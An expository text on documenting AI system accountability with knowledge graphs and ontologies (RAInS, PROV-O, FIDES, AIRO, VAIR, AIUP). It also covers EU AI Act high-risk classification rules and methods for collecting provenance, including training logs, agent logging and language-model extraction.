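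The ontologies distinguish these more clearly than the rule does. The relation *wasAssociatedWith* connects an activity to the person who carried it out, and *hasPermittedAgent* connects a planned step to those who were meant to do it. The ontologies have no relation for legal liability, and should not have one, because a court decides liability later.

### Evidence for a forum

Most of these objections are weaker if the graph only supplies evidence and a forum, such as a court or a regulator, does the judging. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) takes this view of records in general, treating the information that actors share, which it calls "accounts", as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. A forum could hear from Bob's manager, consider the recession and decide what Alice should have foreseen. The attribution rule would then illustrate how an investigator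 might reason from the record, and its incompleteness would not matter much.

This is the most sensible way to read the rule, but SAO's relation *isAccountableFor*, which links a person directly to a result, does not fit it well. When the vendor enters that Bob is accountable for LoanScorer, it assigns responsibility before anything has gone wrong, and it has an interest in choosing someone junior. A hurried investigator might mistake the entry for a finding. It is safer to record who did what and who was supposed to do it, and to treat any direct statement of accountability as the vendor's opinion. A named graph can mark the statement as opinion by identifying who made it.

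### Delegation and bought-in parts

People in companies mostly act for someone else. PROV-O records this with *actedOnBehalfOf*, the relation between Bob and the vendor in the first loan example. Naja and colleagues add that when an accountable agent acts on behalf of another person or an organisation, that other party becomes accountable as well. Bob stays in the record, and the vendor cannot present the fault as his alone. A forum can then choose between judging the individual and holding the company liable.

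When a person has more than one employer, the simple form of the relation doesn't show which one they were acting for in each activity. Suppose Bob is a contractor who built LoanScorer for the vendor in March and installed it for the bank in June. With two plain triples, both companies appear responsible for everything he did. PROV-O has a longer form that ties each delegation to a particular activity, so that the vendor is responsible for the building and the bank for the installation. This form takes more triples, but contractors are common enough in software that a vendor should probably use it by default.

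A delegation triple also does not show what the principal knew. It is the same whether Bob's manager ordered him to skip the bias test or was on holiday when he skipped it. An order is a separate action, so it needs its own entry.

Bought-in parts are made by people who never worked for the vendor. When a designer chooses an existing dataset, Naja and colleagues hold its creator responsible only for the dataset, and the designer responsible for the specification and the decision to use that dataset. RAInS can also record as true or false whether a planned part already exists and is being reused.

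This division works well for the breast-screening example, where the questions should go to the people who chose and approved the dataset. It works less well when the supplier kept quiet about a defect that the designer had no means of finding. The designer still made the decision, but on bad information, and an investigator would need the supplier's record to see who knew about the defect. If the supplier is a large company that publishes only its name, the investigator can't identify the people responsible within it. Anyone who builds on another firm's language model will be in roughly this position.

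### Records of a system in use

The first two versions of RAInS covered design and implementation. Version 3.0 of *The RAInS Ontology* adds deployment and operation. Deployment includes writing manuals, installing the system and training its users, while operation includes configuring, running and maintaining it. While a system is running, the record can contain the input, the model's output, any explanation, the notices shown to users, and a user's decision to override the output. The change log now covers overrides as well as departures from designs and guidelines, and can include the user's reasons.

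The ombudsman could use such a record to see whether a loan officer overrode LoanScorer's recommendation for the rejected applicant, and why. The documentation illustrates the new terms with a face recognition system. A person who configures the system is accountable for its configuration. If it later fails to recognise their face, they are affected by its output, and if they get in with a passcode instead, they are accountable for the override.

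In the ontology, only humans can carry out the older action of deciding, which covers the approval of designs and components, but either a user or a component of the system can carry out the new action of approving an output. A bank could therefore have a complete record in which one program ranked the applications and another approved the ranking. LoanScorer's intended use calls for a loan officer, so the ombudsman should check both whether the ranking was approved and whether a person or a program approved it.

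A bank may process thousands of applications a week, and nobody will fill in a form for each. In 2022 Naja and colleagues expected automatic recording to help most in the operation stage. *FIDES*, by Esnaola-Gonzalez and Bermúdez, applies a smaller system of the same name to models that forecast electricity demand in 122 homes and small commercial buildings on the Spanish island of Lanzarote. Each building had its own model, which made 24 hourly forecasts a day for 62 days. The software turned all 181,536 forecasts into triples without human help.

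Before FIDES, a spreadsheet matched models to buildings, and a database held the forecasts and a few details about the models. For anything else, someone had to run functions on the model itself. With FIDES, a user can start from a single forecast, for example that building 02SX would use 1,113 watt-hours at 11:00 on 25 November 2020. The graph connects that forecast to the model that made it, the 7,423 measurements behind the model, the algorithm and its settings, and the model's typical error in tests, which was about 242 watt-hours, or more than a fifth of the forecast.

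Two data scientists and a system manager evaluated the tool and gave it an average of 80.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. In the open reviews of *FIDES*, one reviewer found the queries very limited and saw no justification for relying on three participants. Esnaola-Gonzalez and Fernandez released version 1.0 of the vocabulary in February 2023 (*The FIDES ontology*). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a minimal model of accountability information about statistical machine learning.

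"Minimal" seems right, because the graph largely leaves out the people involved. Esnaola-Gonzalez and Bermúdez define accountability partly as the ability to hold someone responsible when a decision falls short of the relevant standards. One of their competency questions is what or who generated a given forecast, but in their graph the answer is a predictive model, which they call the "executor". None of their sample questions is about which data scientist built the model or who approved it for use.

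Used together, FIDES could trace a forecast back to a model, and RAInS could trace that model back to people. Both take their term for a model from ML Schema, so a shared identifier could connect them. Someone would first have to reconcile the definitions, because FIDES treats the model as an agent that carries out a task, while RAInS treats it as an item of information in a report.

### When an AI agent did the work

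A graph can name software even if, as Naja and colleagues assume, only people and organisations are legally responsible. RAInS already has terms for software that collects data, preprocesses it or checks it for bias.

Version 2.0 of *The RAInS Ontology* defined an accountable agent as an agent, "typically a human", that can be held accountable for its actions. Version 3.0 also allows components of the AI system to count as accountable for what they do within the system. This is only for documentation, and version 3.0 states that legal accountability should be traced to the human who answers for the component.

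Using "accountable agent" for software as well as for people and organisations is risky. A query for everyone accountable for a refused loan might return only LoanScorer, and a bank could pass this on as a complete answer. It would be clearer to keep the term for people and organisations and to record software as a software agent, which PROV-O already permits.

The new definition also leaves out the common case of an AI agent that builds a system, because it covers components of the finished system and the agent is usually not one of them. Suppose Bob gives a coding agent Alice's design and some instructions, and the agent writes the code and trains LoanScorer. The vendor could record this with PROV-O's existing relations.

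| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Building | wasAssociatedWith | CodingAgent |
| Building | used | LoanDesign |
| Building | used | BobsInstructions |
| CodingAgent | actedOnBehalfOf | Bob |
| Bob | actedOnBehalfOf | Vendor |
| Reviewing | used | LoanScorer |
| Reviewing | wasAssociatedWith | Bob |

The entry for the agent should include its exact version, because a newer one might behave differently when an investigator repeats the task. The graph should also include Bob's instructions, because they guide the agent roughly as Alice's design guides Bob. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent ignored a sound instruction or followed a bad one.

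The attribution rule fails when the agent departs from a sound design and sound instructions, because the analogue of "Bob alone" would be "the agent alone", which the premise excludes. Following the delegation leads to Bob and through him to the vendor. If the agent counts as a bought-in part, its maker answers for the agent itself and the vendor for choosing to use it. All of these parties belong in the record, but how much blame each deserves is for the forum to decide.

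It would be unfair to hold Bob responsible for everything merely because his is the nearest human name in the graph. Much depends on whether he could realistically have checked the work, and the graph can help show this if it records the review as a separate activity with start and end times. If the agent wrote 9,000 lines of code and the review lasted four minutes, Bob did not read them. The ombudsman would still have to find out whether he was careless or his manager gave him only four minutes.

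## Recording intended uses, users and affected people

LoanScorer's record gives its intended use as a sentence of free text, so a program that fetches the record cannot determine whom the ranking of loan applications affects, who acts on it or which laws apply. A language model could infer most of this, but its interpretation might change from one run to the next, and nobody could check it against what the vendor meant. It is safer for the vendor to record the parts of the intended use separately.

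Changing a single part can change the system's legal position. The EU AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring covers systems that score people. If the bank used the same software to rank applications from companies, this category would no longer apply, even though the bank, the task and the loan officer would be the same.

The Act defines intended purpose broadly. As the law firm Freshfields explains, it is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, therefore treats intended purpose as a combination of components and uses the word "purpose" for only one of them, the end goal.

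### Five questions about a use

Annex III of the Act describes 25 kinds of high-risk use in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Golpayegani annotated each description, looked for the smallest set of concepts that would tell all 25 apart, and found that five were enough. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis first published the five concepts in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (2023).

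| Concept | Question | Answer for LoanScorer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | In which area or sector do people use the system? | Private services |
| Purpose | What is the end goal? | Assessing creditworthiness |
| Capability | Which technical ability serves that goal? | Profiling |
| AI user, or deployer | Who uses the system under their own authority? | The bank |
| AI subject | Whom does the system assess or affect? | People applying for personal loans |

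Purpose and capability are easy to confuse. Facial recognition is a capability, and unlocking a phone or finding a suspect in a crowd is a purpose it can serve. For most of the 25 uses, the capability doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. But a lie detector that the police use on someone is high-risk whatever the purpose.

The fourth concept is called the AI user in Golpayegani and colleagues' 2026 paper and the deployer in the thesis and its rules. A record should include both, because they can be different parties. For example, the bank deploys LoanScorer, but the loan officer looks at the ranking and is the person an ombudsman would want to interview.

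These concepts belong to the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which has 56 classes and 61 relations for describing a system, its use and its risks. A companion vocabulary, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies standard terms for filling them in. Its 402 classes include 118 purposes, 32 capabilities, 17 kinds of AI subject and 11 domains. Without standard terms, one university might enter "exam supervision" and another "stopping cheats", and a program could not match the two entries as the same purpose.

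AIRO also separates a risk's consequence, its direct outcome, from its impact on people. If LoanScorer wrongly scores an applicant, the consequence might be a refused loan, and the impact might be that a family cannot repair its roof. VAIR lists only five kinds of impact. Golpayegani says VAIR is short of risk terms partly because its sources contained little about risks and partly because risks depend so much on context.

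Neither vocabulary can describe the activities of the people who built a system, so the vendor would still need RAInS to record what Alice and Bob did. The vendor could connect the two descriptions through LoanScorer's identifier.

### An exam-monitoring system

To demonstrate AIRO and VAIR, the researchers invented Proctify, which watches students through a webcam during online exams. The software analyses the position of the head, the direction of the gaze and the features of the face. A model then decides whether the student is behaving suspiciously, for example by looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If so, Proctify raises an alarm and an instructor decides what to do. These are some of its triples in plain words:

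| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Proctify | has provider | AIEduX (an invented company) |
| Proctify | has domain | Education |
| Proctify | has purpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during a test |
| Proctify | has capability | Facial recognition |
| Proctify | has deployer | A university |
| Proctify | has AI user | An instructor |
| Proctify | has AI subject | Students |
| Proctify | has AI subject | Other people in the room |
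| Proctify | has risk | Inaccuracy for darker skin |

A record keeper could easily forget other people in the room with a student. The students have agreed to be filmed and know that they must be alone, but a flatmate who walks in has not agreed, and Proctify has to analyse the flatmate's image to detect a third person. Listing such people matters because they never use the system and may not know that it exists, so they are unlikely to ask to be included in the record.

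The rule for exam monitoring applies when the domain is education, the purpose is monitoring or detecting prohibited behaviour during a test, the deployer is an educational or vocational training institution, and the AI subject is a student. Proctify meets all four conditions, so it is likely to be high-risk. The rule applies whatever the system's capability, so software that detected cheating by logging keystrokes instead of using facial recognition would fall into the same category.

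Golpayegani wrote the rules in SHACL, which produces a report only when data break a rule. Each rule therefore forbids a system from meeting all the conditions that would make it high-risk. A high-risk system breaks the rule, and the report names the relevant clause of Annex III. Golpayegani tested every rule on two invented systems, one that should trigger it and one that should not.

Two tests per rule are too few and could easily miss a flaw in the published rule for police profiling. The rule's SHACL check applies to every value in the record, so the rule is triggered only if all of a system's purposes are on the list for police work. A record with no purpose also counts as a match. A system for investigating crimes and scheduling patrols would not trigger the rule. Proctify's full record also lists video analysis and facial behaviour analysis as purposes, so an exam rule built on the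 same pattern would probably miss Proctify. SHACL can instead require that at least one value match, which is an easy fix.

The exam rule also seems narrower than the law. The clause covers tests "in the context of or within" educational institutions, but the rule requires the institution itself to deploy the system. If a university hired a company to supervise its exams and that company chose and ran Proctify, the rule would not apply, although the clause probably would.

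A perfect match only makes a system *likely* to be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The five concepts are not enough to determine whether a risk is significant.

Having an instructor check its alarms would not exempt AIEduX from high-risk classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) clarify that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. For the same reason, the loan officer's involvement would not exempt LoanScorer.

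The ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?* is a free online form where anyone can try the five questions. It comes with a warning that it offers guidance, not legal advice, and does not check for practices that the Act bans.

### Two systems from incident reports

Golpayegani and colleagues also modelled two real systems, using a public repository of more than 2,200 media-reported incidents. One was the facial recognition Uber used to check that the driver was the registered account holder. If the software failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract and their licences. The failures particularly affected drivers from ethnic minorities and led to unfair dismissals.

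The researchers class the system as high-risk because it helped make decisions about people's terms of work. The employment rule covers decisions to end a contract but not identity checks, so a record that listed only "verifying identity" as the purpose would not trigger it. Whoever records the purpose therefore has to trace the system's output to the decision it leads to.

VioGén, the second system, belongs to Spain's Ministry of the Interior. Police use it to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person, which affects whether the victim gets protection. Victims answer a questionnaire, and ambiguous questions or bad timing could distort the score. Officers can raise the score if they think it is too low, but an external audit found that in most cases they trusted the score despite warning signs.

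VioGén probably falls into two high-risk categories, one for police assessments of potential victims and another for access to public assistance. It also shows why a statement of intended use is not enough. The audit of what officers did suggests that their power to correct the score is not a working safeguard. The police could still truthfully record that officers have this power, and a reader would assume that the safeguard works.

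The three graphs show that AIRO and VAIR can describe quite different systems in the same terms. They are weaker evidence that a company could do so, because the researchers invented one system and described the other two from public reports. The researchers also acknowledge that they used a small set of illustrative examples.

### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

A provider also needs to tell deployers what they must not do with a system and what they must do when using it. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is W3C's standard vocabulary for such rules. *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for documenting AI systems, suggested using it to write intended uses as permissions and precluded uses as prohibitions. *AIUP* (Golpayegani, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a vocabulary for AI use policies, in which conditions of use are written as duties.

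The thesis version describes each use with the five concepts plus two more, the data that the system processes and the kind of place where people use it. For LoanScorer, a policy might contain the following:

| Part of the policy | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Intended use | The bank may use LoanScorer to assess people applying for personal loans |
| Prohibition | Precluded use | The bank may not use it to assess job applicants |
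| Duty | Condition of use | A loan officer must review every recommendation |
| Duty | Condition of use | The bank must report serious incidents to the vendor |

The phrase "for a loan officer to review" is now recorded separately as a duty, so a program can list everything the vendor requires of the bank. In the published policy for Proctify, AIEduX permits use of the system in education to detect prohibited student behaviour during tests. It also imposes a duty on the deployer to train the system's users so that they don't rely too much on the alarms.

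A policy can be an offer from the provider, a request from a deployer or an agreement between them, so software can compare an offer with a request before anyone signs a contract. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) proposes a formal method that translates each policy into a query about possible states of the world. In the simplest case, let *P* be the situations the vendor permits and *R* those the bank's request describes. The request fits if *R* ⊆ *P*, meaning that the vendor permits everything the bank wants to do. If the bank also wants to score job applicants, which the vendor does not permit, the request does not fit.

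Such a method is necessary because many applications have used ODRL, each interpreting policies in its own way, so two programs could disagree about the same pair of policies. In a small instance of this problem, Golpayegani and colleagues could not tell whether ODRL's "is a" test accepts narrower categories, such as a particular kind of exam monitoring when the policy names exam monitoring in general. So they added their own test that accepts them.

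### Stating a limit and enforcing it

Recording a prohibition in a graph instead of a PDF does not make it harder for a bank to violate. *Open Digital Rights Enforcement Framework (ODRE)* (2024) makes the general point that RDF expresses policies but gives them no behaviour, and proposes combining ODRL with other languages so that software can enforce them.

What a vendor can enforce through software depends on who runs the system. If AIEduX hosts Proctify on its own servers, it can give accounts only to schools and universities. It could also keep an account locked until the university confirms that its instructors have had their training, but it cannot make them think critically about an alarm. If the bank runs LoanScorer on its own computers, the vendor can control very little after the sale and has to rely on the contract and perhaps an audit.

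A record should therefore describe the means of enforcement separately from the limit. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored companies on what they disclosed about their AI models, scored the two separately. A company earned one point for disclosing at least two of its permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, and another for explaining how it enforced its policy. It could not earn the second point with a single line reserving the right to close accounts, but it could by admitting that it did not enforce its policy. This seems right, because readers learn from the admission how little protection the policy gives them.

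### When a dataset and a system have different uses

Datasets have intended uses too. Naja and colleagues caught the unsuitable training dataset in their breast-screening example by comparing its stated use with the classifier's. This works well for a single dataset, but a company with hundreds would want a program to make the comparison.

AIUP policies can apply to datasets as well as systems, so a program could follow the links from a system to its training data and check whether the dataset's policy permits the system's purpose. Both policies would need to use the same terms. If one mentioned "production-ready solutions" and the other "screening mammograms", a person would still have to notice the conflict.

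Some of the program's warnings would be false alarms, because a dataset that is unsuitable for a finished product may be fine for an early experiment. The record therefore has to state what the team used the dataset for. The program would also miss errors. CBIS-DDSM, an American dataset in the breast-screening record, could have exactly the same stated purpose as a Scottish screening programme, even if the patients or the scanners differed in ways that made the classifier less accurate. For the program to detect this, the record would have to describe the patients in more detail than VAIR's 17 kinds of AI subject allow.

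### Purposes worded to avoid a category

A company has good reason to word a system's stated purpose carefully when that purpose can bring legal duties. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2025) encountered this problem in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* when they extended their rules to banned practices. One ban covers systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, but providers rarely, if ever, state this purpose. The researchers therefore treat the manipulation as a consequence of using the system.

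Golpayegani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend to trick them into sending money. Its recorded purpose is only to hold a human-like conversation, which sounds harmless. The rule instead relies on the combination of a deceptive capability, an impaired decision and severe financial harm. The rule would help an investigator who fills in the record after the fraud, but the fraudster has no reason to enter this information. They also note that judging the harm takes legal interpretation, and that lawyers and policymakers still need to check the team's reading of the Act.

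Milder cases are probably more common. The vendor could advertise LoanScorer as a way to decide who gets a loan, then describe it in the contract as a tool for sorting documents. Freshfields points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, adds that the stated purpose must be consistent across all of a provider's materials. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

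A knowledge graph can make inconsistencies easier to find if it stores the purpose stated in each document in a separate named graph. A query could then list every system whose advertisement and contract state different purposes. The vendor is unlikely to copy an embarrassing advertisement into its own record, so a regulator or a competitor may have to add it.

### Models without a short list of uses

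The five questions have no useful answers for a general-purpose language model, which people can use in almost any domain for almost any purpose. Golpayegani and colleagues leave the Act's requirements for such models out of AIRO and VAIR because the Act handles their risks differently. The first AIUP paper left the details of policies for such models to future work. The thesis added a term for them, but its terms for the parties to a policy are still general.

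Companies usually deal with this by listing what customers may not do. William Fry's *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI* describes these lists as a critical mechanism for complying with laws such as the AI Act. In AIUP, a company could record a broad permission followed by a series of prohibitions. Anyone who then searched the graph for the model's purpose would learn only that it was for any use not prohibited. According to Gowling WLG, the draft guidelines go further and require providers of general-purpose systems to describe the different uses, although no provider can foresee all of them.

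It makes more sense to record the use with the deployment, where somebody chooses it. Suppose the bank replaces LoanScorer with a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank loan applications. The bank's deployment can have its own entry that lists its domain, purpose and subjects and links to the model. If a thousand companies used the same model, each could have an entry as specific as the one for Proctify.

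This arrangement also fits the law. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, says that under Article 25 a deployer that repurposes an AI system for an Annex III use becomes its provider. The bank itself would then have to document the purpose. Secure Privacy adds that the draft guidelines treat several components as one system if they jointly influence a high-risk decision. If one AI agent summarises the applications and another ranks them, the graph should have an entry for the combination, since perhaps neither agent's own purpose matches a rule.

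Informal use is much harder to record. A loan officer who pastes applications into a chatbot without telling anyone creates no entry, and the bank may not realise that its duties have changed. Logs might reveal this use later, but they don't show what anybody intended the model for.

### Keeping up with the law

The categories can change. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The general concepts barely changed, but the lists of purposes and other specific terms kept growing, so the researchers split their single ontology into AIRO and VAIR. When lawmakers dropped a use from Annex III, the researchers kept its purpose in VAIR so that older records that use the term still make sense.

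More changes are likely, because the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses without a new law. Deadlines can also change. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged.

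Golpayegani wrote SHACL rules for both an earlier draft of the Act and the final text, so a user can check one description against either version. The vendor of LoanScorer should therefore store its answers to the five questions separately from the classification, and record the date of each classification and the version of the rules that produced it. After an amendment, it can run the new rules on the old answers. If it had kept only the label "high-risk", somebody would have to work out the purpose, the deployer and the affected people again.

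## Getting the information into the graph

For LoanScorer, the vendor now plans to record Alice's specification, Bob's test results, an approval and the answers to five questions about the intended use. It has to turn all of this into triples. People can type the information into forms, a program can convert records that already have labelled fields, software can log events as they happen, and a language model can extract facts from documents. The vendor will probably need a mixture of these methods, because logs don't include the reasons for events and people forget details.

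### What developers forget or leave out

In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) studied how hard it is to write FactSheets, the IBM documents that describe a whole AI service. They interviewed six data scientists and asked nine developers to fill in a FactSheet for a model of their own, starting from a sample with 39 questions. Six of the nine then tried a version with ten questions and an hour of help from a researcher, but still found it difficult and time-consuming.

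Some developers had forgotten how they transformed their training data or which settings they had tried. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to recover the transformations, even though the dataset had only 25 columns and 1,000 rows and the data scientist who had done the work was still available. The answer was in a Python notebook. An ombudsman who asks about LoanScorer two years after Bob has left should expect such details to be harder to recover.

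Developers also left gaps for reasons largely unrelated to memory. Most assumed bias was not an issue for their model and answered that the question about it did not apply, even when further questioning showed that it might. Several worried about revealing proprietary details. Many found it hard to guess what readers would need to know.

Naja and colleagues take five barriers from this study:

- collecting the information takes too much time and effort;
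- some facts need a human author, whose answers may be incomplete or poor;
- people often have to recall facts later instead of recording them at the time;
- developers use many different tools, which need an open way to send facts to one place;
- different readers need different views of the same facts.

They write that their approach "overcomes all of these barriers". They support this by describing what their software can do, not by measuring what happened when developers used it.

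### Web forms built from a plan

The software is the Accountability Fabric, the prototype that the lawyers and computing experts saw at the workshops. *The Accountability Fabric* (Markovic, Naja and colleagues, 2021) describes two tools for collecting information. Someone such as a project manager uses the Plan Designer to draw up the accountability plan and any constraints on its steps. The Provenance Collector then generates a web form from the plan.

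For the training step, Bob would get a form with questions about the model he had built. He would type ordinary text, and the software would create the triples and link them to the plan. If the vendor later added a step for bias testing, the form would change with the plan, so nobody would have to program a new one.

RAInS, the vocabulary behind the forms, has two types of constraint. Software can check one type, such as whether a limitation exists or a number falls within a given range, but a person has to check the other, such as whether the model's tester had the right expertise. The software can also detect an impossible order of events, such as a claim that a model was evaluated before it was built.

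Bob sees these warnings while he is still working and can remember the answer. But an automatic check can only confirm that he entered something. If he types "none known" under limitations, the warning disappears. The developers who dismissed the question about bias could have passed this check just as easily. As a partial remedy, Hind and colleagues suggest taking users through a series of smaller questions whenever they tend to mark a question as not applicable.

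The Fabric plausibly helps with timing, and its shared vocabulary gives other tools a common format. It does less to reduce effort, since developers struggled with ten questions and putting 127 into a web form does not make them easier to answer. Markovic and colleagues had not yet tested the tools with developers, managers or lawyers, and Naja and colleagues acknowledge having no solution for organisational obstacles, such as company rules against disclosing sensitive information.

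The best available figure for how long manual entry takes is the ten hours an ontology engineer spent on the energy-forecasting record of Neumaier and colleagues, or about 100 seconds per triple. Using a form should be cheaper, since it doesn't require an ontology engineer, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Converting records that already have fields

The Fabric also includes a Python script for developers who already use the Model Card Toolkit. The script runs in the notebook where the developer writes code and turns each labelled field of the toolkit's output into triples, so the contents of the limitations field become a limitation in the graph. If the plan requires a limitation and the card has none, the script displays a warning in the notebook. The Fabric can also display parts of the graph as a model card, so a team that likes model cards can keep using them.

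Conversion is easy once somebody has decided which field corresponds to which term, and it works at a large scale. *Benchmarking Recommendation, Classification, and Tracing Based on Hugging Face Knowledge Graph* (2025) converted the structured fields on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, into a graph with 2.6 million nodes and 6.2 million links. The links show, among other things, who published each model and which model it came from. These links would help the vendor if LoanScorer were an adapted version of a public model.

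However, a converter can only work with the fields it gets. The publisher of Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears as "Qwen", which is an account name, so the converter cannot record who at Qwen approved the release.

### Logging events as they happen

Developers who train a model many times often use an experiment tracker, such as MLflow, to log each attempt so that they can compare them. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the vast majority of machine learning frameworks save this information in proprietary formats, which makes it hard to share or combine. One solution is to export it afterwards with MLflow2PROV, which extracts a PROV graph from MLflow's records and adds information from Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their code.

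Another solution is to log in a PROV format from the start. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, present a library for this. Bob would add one line at the start of his training script and one at the end. In between, he would add a line for each thing he wanted to log:

- parameters, which stay fixed during a run, such as the learning rate;
- metrics, which change as training proceeds, such as the model's error or the power it consumes;
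- artifacts, which are files such as source code and saved versions of the model.

The library automatically adds some information, including the other software libraries that the script requires. It then writes everything to a PROV-JSON file. PROV-JSON uses the same entities, activities and agents as PROV-O, so although it is not RDF, translating it into triples is fairly mechanical. When training runs on many processors, each process writes its own file and a further record links them. Padovani and colleagues used the library in experiments on more than 500 graphics processors, but they do not report how much the logging slowed training.

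A log like this is better evidence than Bob's memory of the things it covers, but it leaves out much of what the ombudsman wants to know.

| Question about LoanScorer | What a training log can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| When did Bob train it? | Start and end times | Whether he was under pressure to finish |
| How did he train it? | Settings and software versions | Why he chose them |
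| What data did he use? | The dataset, if he logged it | Whether anyone checked that it was suitable |
| Did he test for bias against older applicants? | The result, if he ran the test and logged it | Who told him to skip it |
| Who approved the release? | Nothing | The person and their grounds |
| What is it for? | Nothing | The intended purpose, users and affected people |

Hind and colleagues similarly distinguished what a platform can compute automatically, such as a model's accuracy, from what only a knowledgeable person can state, such as its intended use or the situations in which nobody should use it. Bob also controls much of what goes into the log. He could forget to log the dataset, or switch logging off for an embarrassing run.

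Connecting the log to the form would be sensible. If Alice's specification includes applicants' postcodes and the log of the training run shows that Bob dropped them, the software could immediately prompt him for the reason. Answering would take him a minute, whereas an investigator might need days to reconstruct the reason later. Similarly, Hind and colleagues recommend letting people post a short description from whatever tool they are using.

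Such connections should be more common. The energy-forecasting system already used MLflow, but Neumaier and colleagues leave extracting information from the MLflow logs to future work.

### Logging what AI agents do

Software can log more of the process when an AI agent does the work, because the instructions and replies already pass through a computer as text. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with terms for agents, the tools they run, the prompts they send to a language model and the responses they get. A programmer marks each tool with one extra line of code and sends calls to the language model through a wrapper, which stores the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The resulting graph links each decision to the tool that produced it, the model call and the data behind it.

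The example comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are developing an automated process for 3D printing metal parts. A simulation scores the options for controlling the next layer, and an agent prompts GPT-4o to pick one. Each decision influences the next, so a mistake in layer 2 could spoil every layer above it. A researcher who notices a strange decision can use the graph to retrieve the prompt and response behind it and find the later layers it affected.

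Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They describe five such queries on a workflow that mimics the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The queries show that the graph holds the right links, but not whether it helps people find errors faster than ordinary logs would.

One of the five queries is meant to find the reasoning behind a decision, but it retrieves the language model's response, which may not describe what led to the decision. The responsible people are also hard to find. PROV-AGENT associates people and organisations with a whole campaign of work, not with each prompt, and the first version of the software records only an ID and a name for the agent itself. If Bob had used it with his coding agent, the graph would contain his instructions but might not show that he wrote them or that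 anyone reviewed the result.

### Extracting facts with language models

Much of the information about older systems exists only as prose. A language model given a document and a list of the ontology's terms can produce triples or filled-in fields. How well this works depends heavily on the task.

Picking out a fixed set of fields is fairly easy. *PTMPicker* (2025) did this for model cards to help developers choose a model, and two researchers who checked 100 cards by hand found the extraction 95% accurate. *MetaGraph* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn research papers on language processing in finance into a graph of tasks, datasets, models and limitations. In a check on 12 papers, it missed two tasks and one model and invented nothing. This is encouraging, but 12 papers are very few. Even if one paper in five led to an invented fact, there would be about a 7% chance of finding none in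 12 papers.

Finding arbitrary relations in free text is much harder. Researchers usually score this task with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted facts that are right) with recall (the share of the right facts that the system found). *LEC-KG* (2026) extracted triples from documents about sustainable development and reached an F1 of 37%, against 26% for a language model given only a few examples. Its precision was 35%, so about two in three extracted triples were wrong. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) tried eight open models on French text with a basic prompt, and the best scored around 50%. All eight were small, and the strongest models available now would probably do better. Neither study used AI documentation, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a vendor could expect.

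*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) is the most relevant study. It produced model cards with standard sections, which a script could convert to triples. The researchers first had a language model rearrange 48 existing cards into a standard template without adding anything. The typical card lost 4.5% of its information, and the researchers had to correct invented or misread content in 147 of the 1,440 subsections, about one in ten.

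These errors often appeared under intended users and ethical considerations, where the language model added intentions that the developers had not stated. Toma and colleagues consider the risk small because the additions were vague and easy to spot. Such additions could do more harm in an accountability record. If the model added "credit unions" to LoanScorer's intended users, an investigator might conclude that the vendor had meant the system for them.

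Toma and colleagues then had a language model write new cards for the same 48 AI models, using the papers, configuration files and other material in their repositories. Two other language models checked every section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. By this check, 26 cards were correct and the rest had one to three wrong sections each. The researchers did not verify these results by hand. In about 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset. Another 23% were unsupported guesses.

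Sometimes the sources conflicted. The configuration file for BLOOM, an open language model, gives a vocabulary size of 250,880, while the paper gives 250,680. A card usually has room for only one number, but a graph can keep the conflict visible by storing both, each in a named graph that identifies its source.

### Keeping the source next to the triple

An extracted triple looks exactly like one that Bob typed himself, so the graph has to record where it came from. *MetaGAI* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for four things in every field: the answer, a word-for-word quotation that supports it, a level of confidence and the source. For LoanScorer, the vendor could store the following:

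| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Extracted statement | LoanScorer has AI user: loan officer |
| Supporting quotation | "for a loan officer to review" |
| Source | Product description, version 2 |
| Extracted by | Name and version of the language model |
| Confidence | High |
| Reviewed by | Nobody yet |

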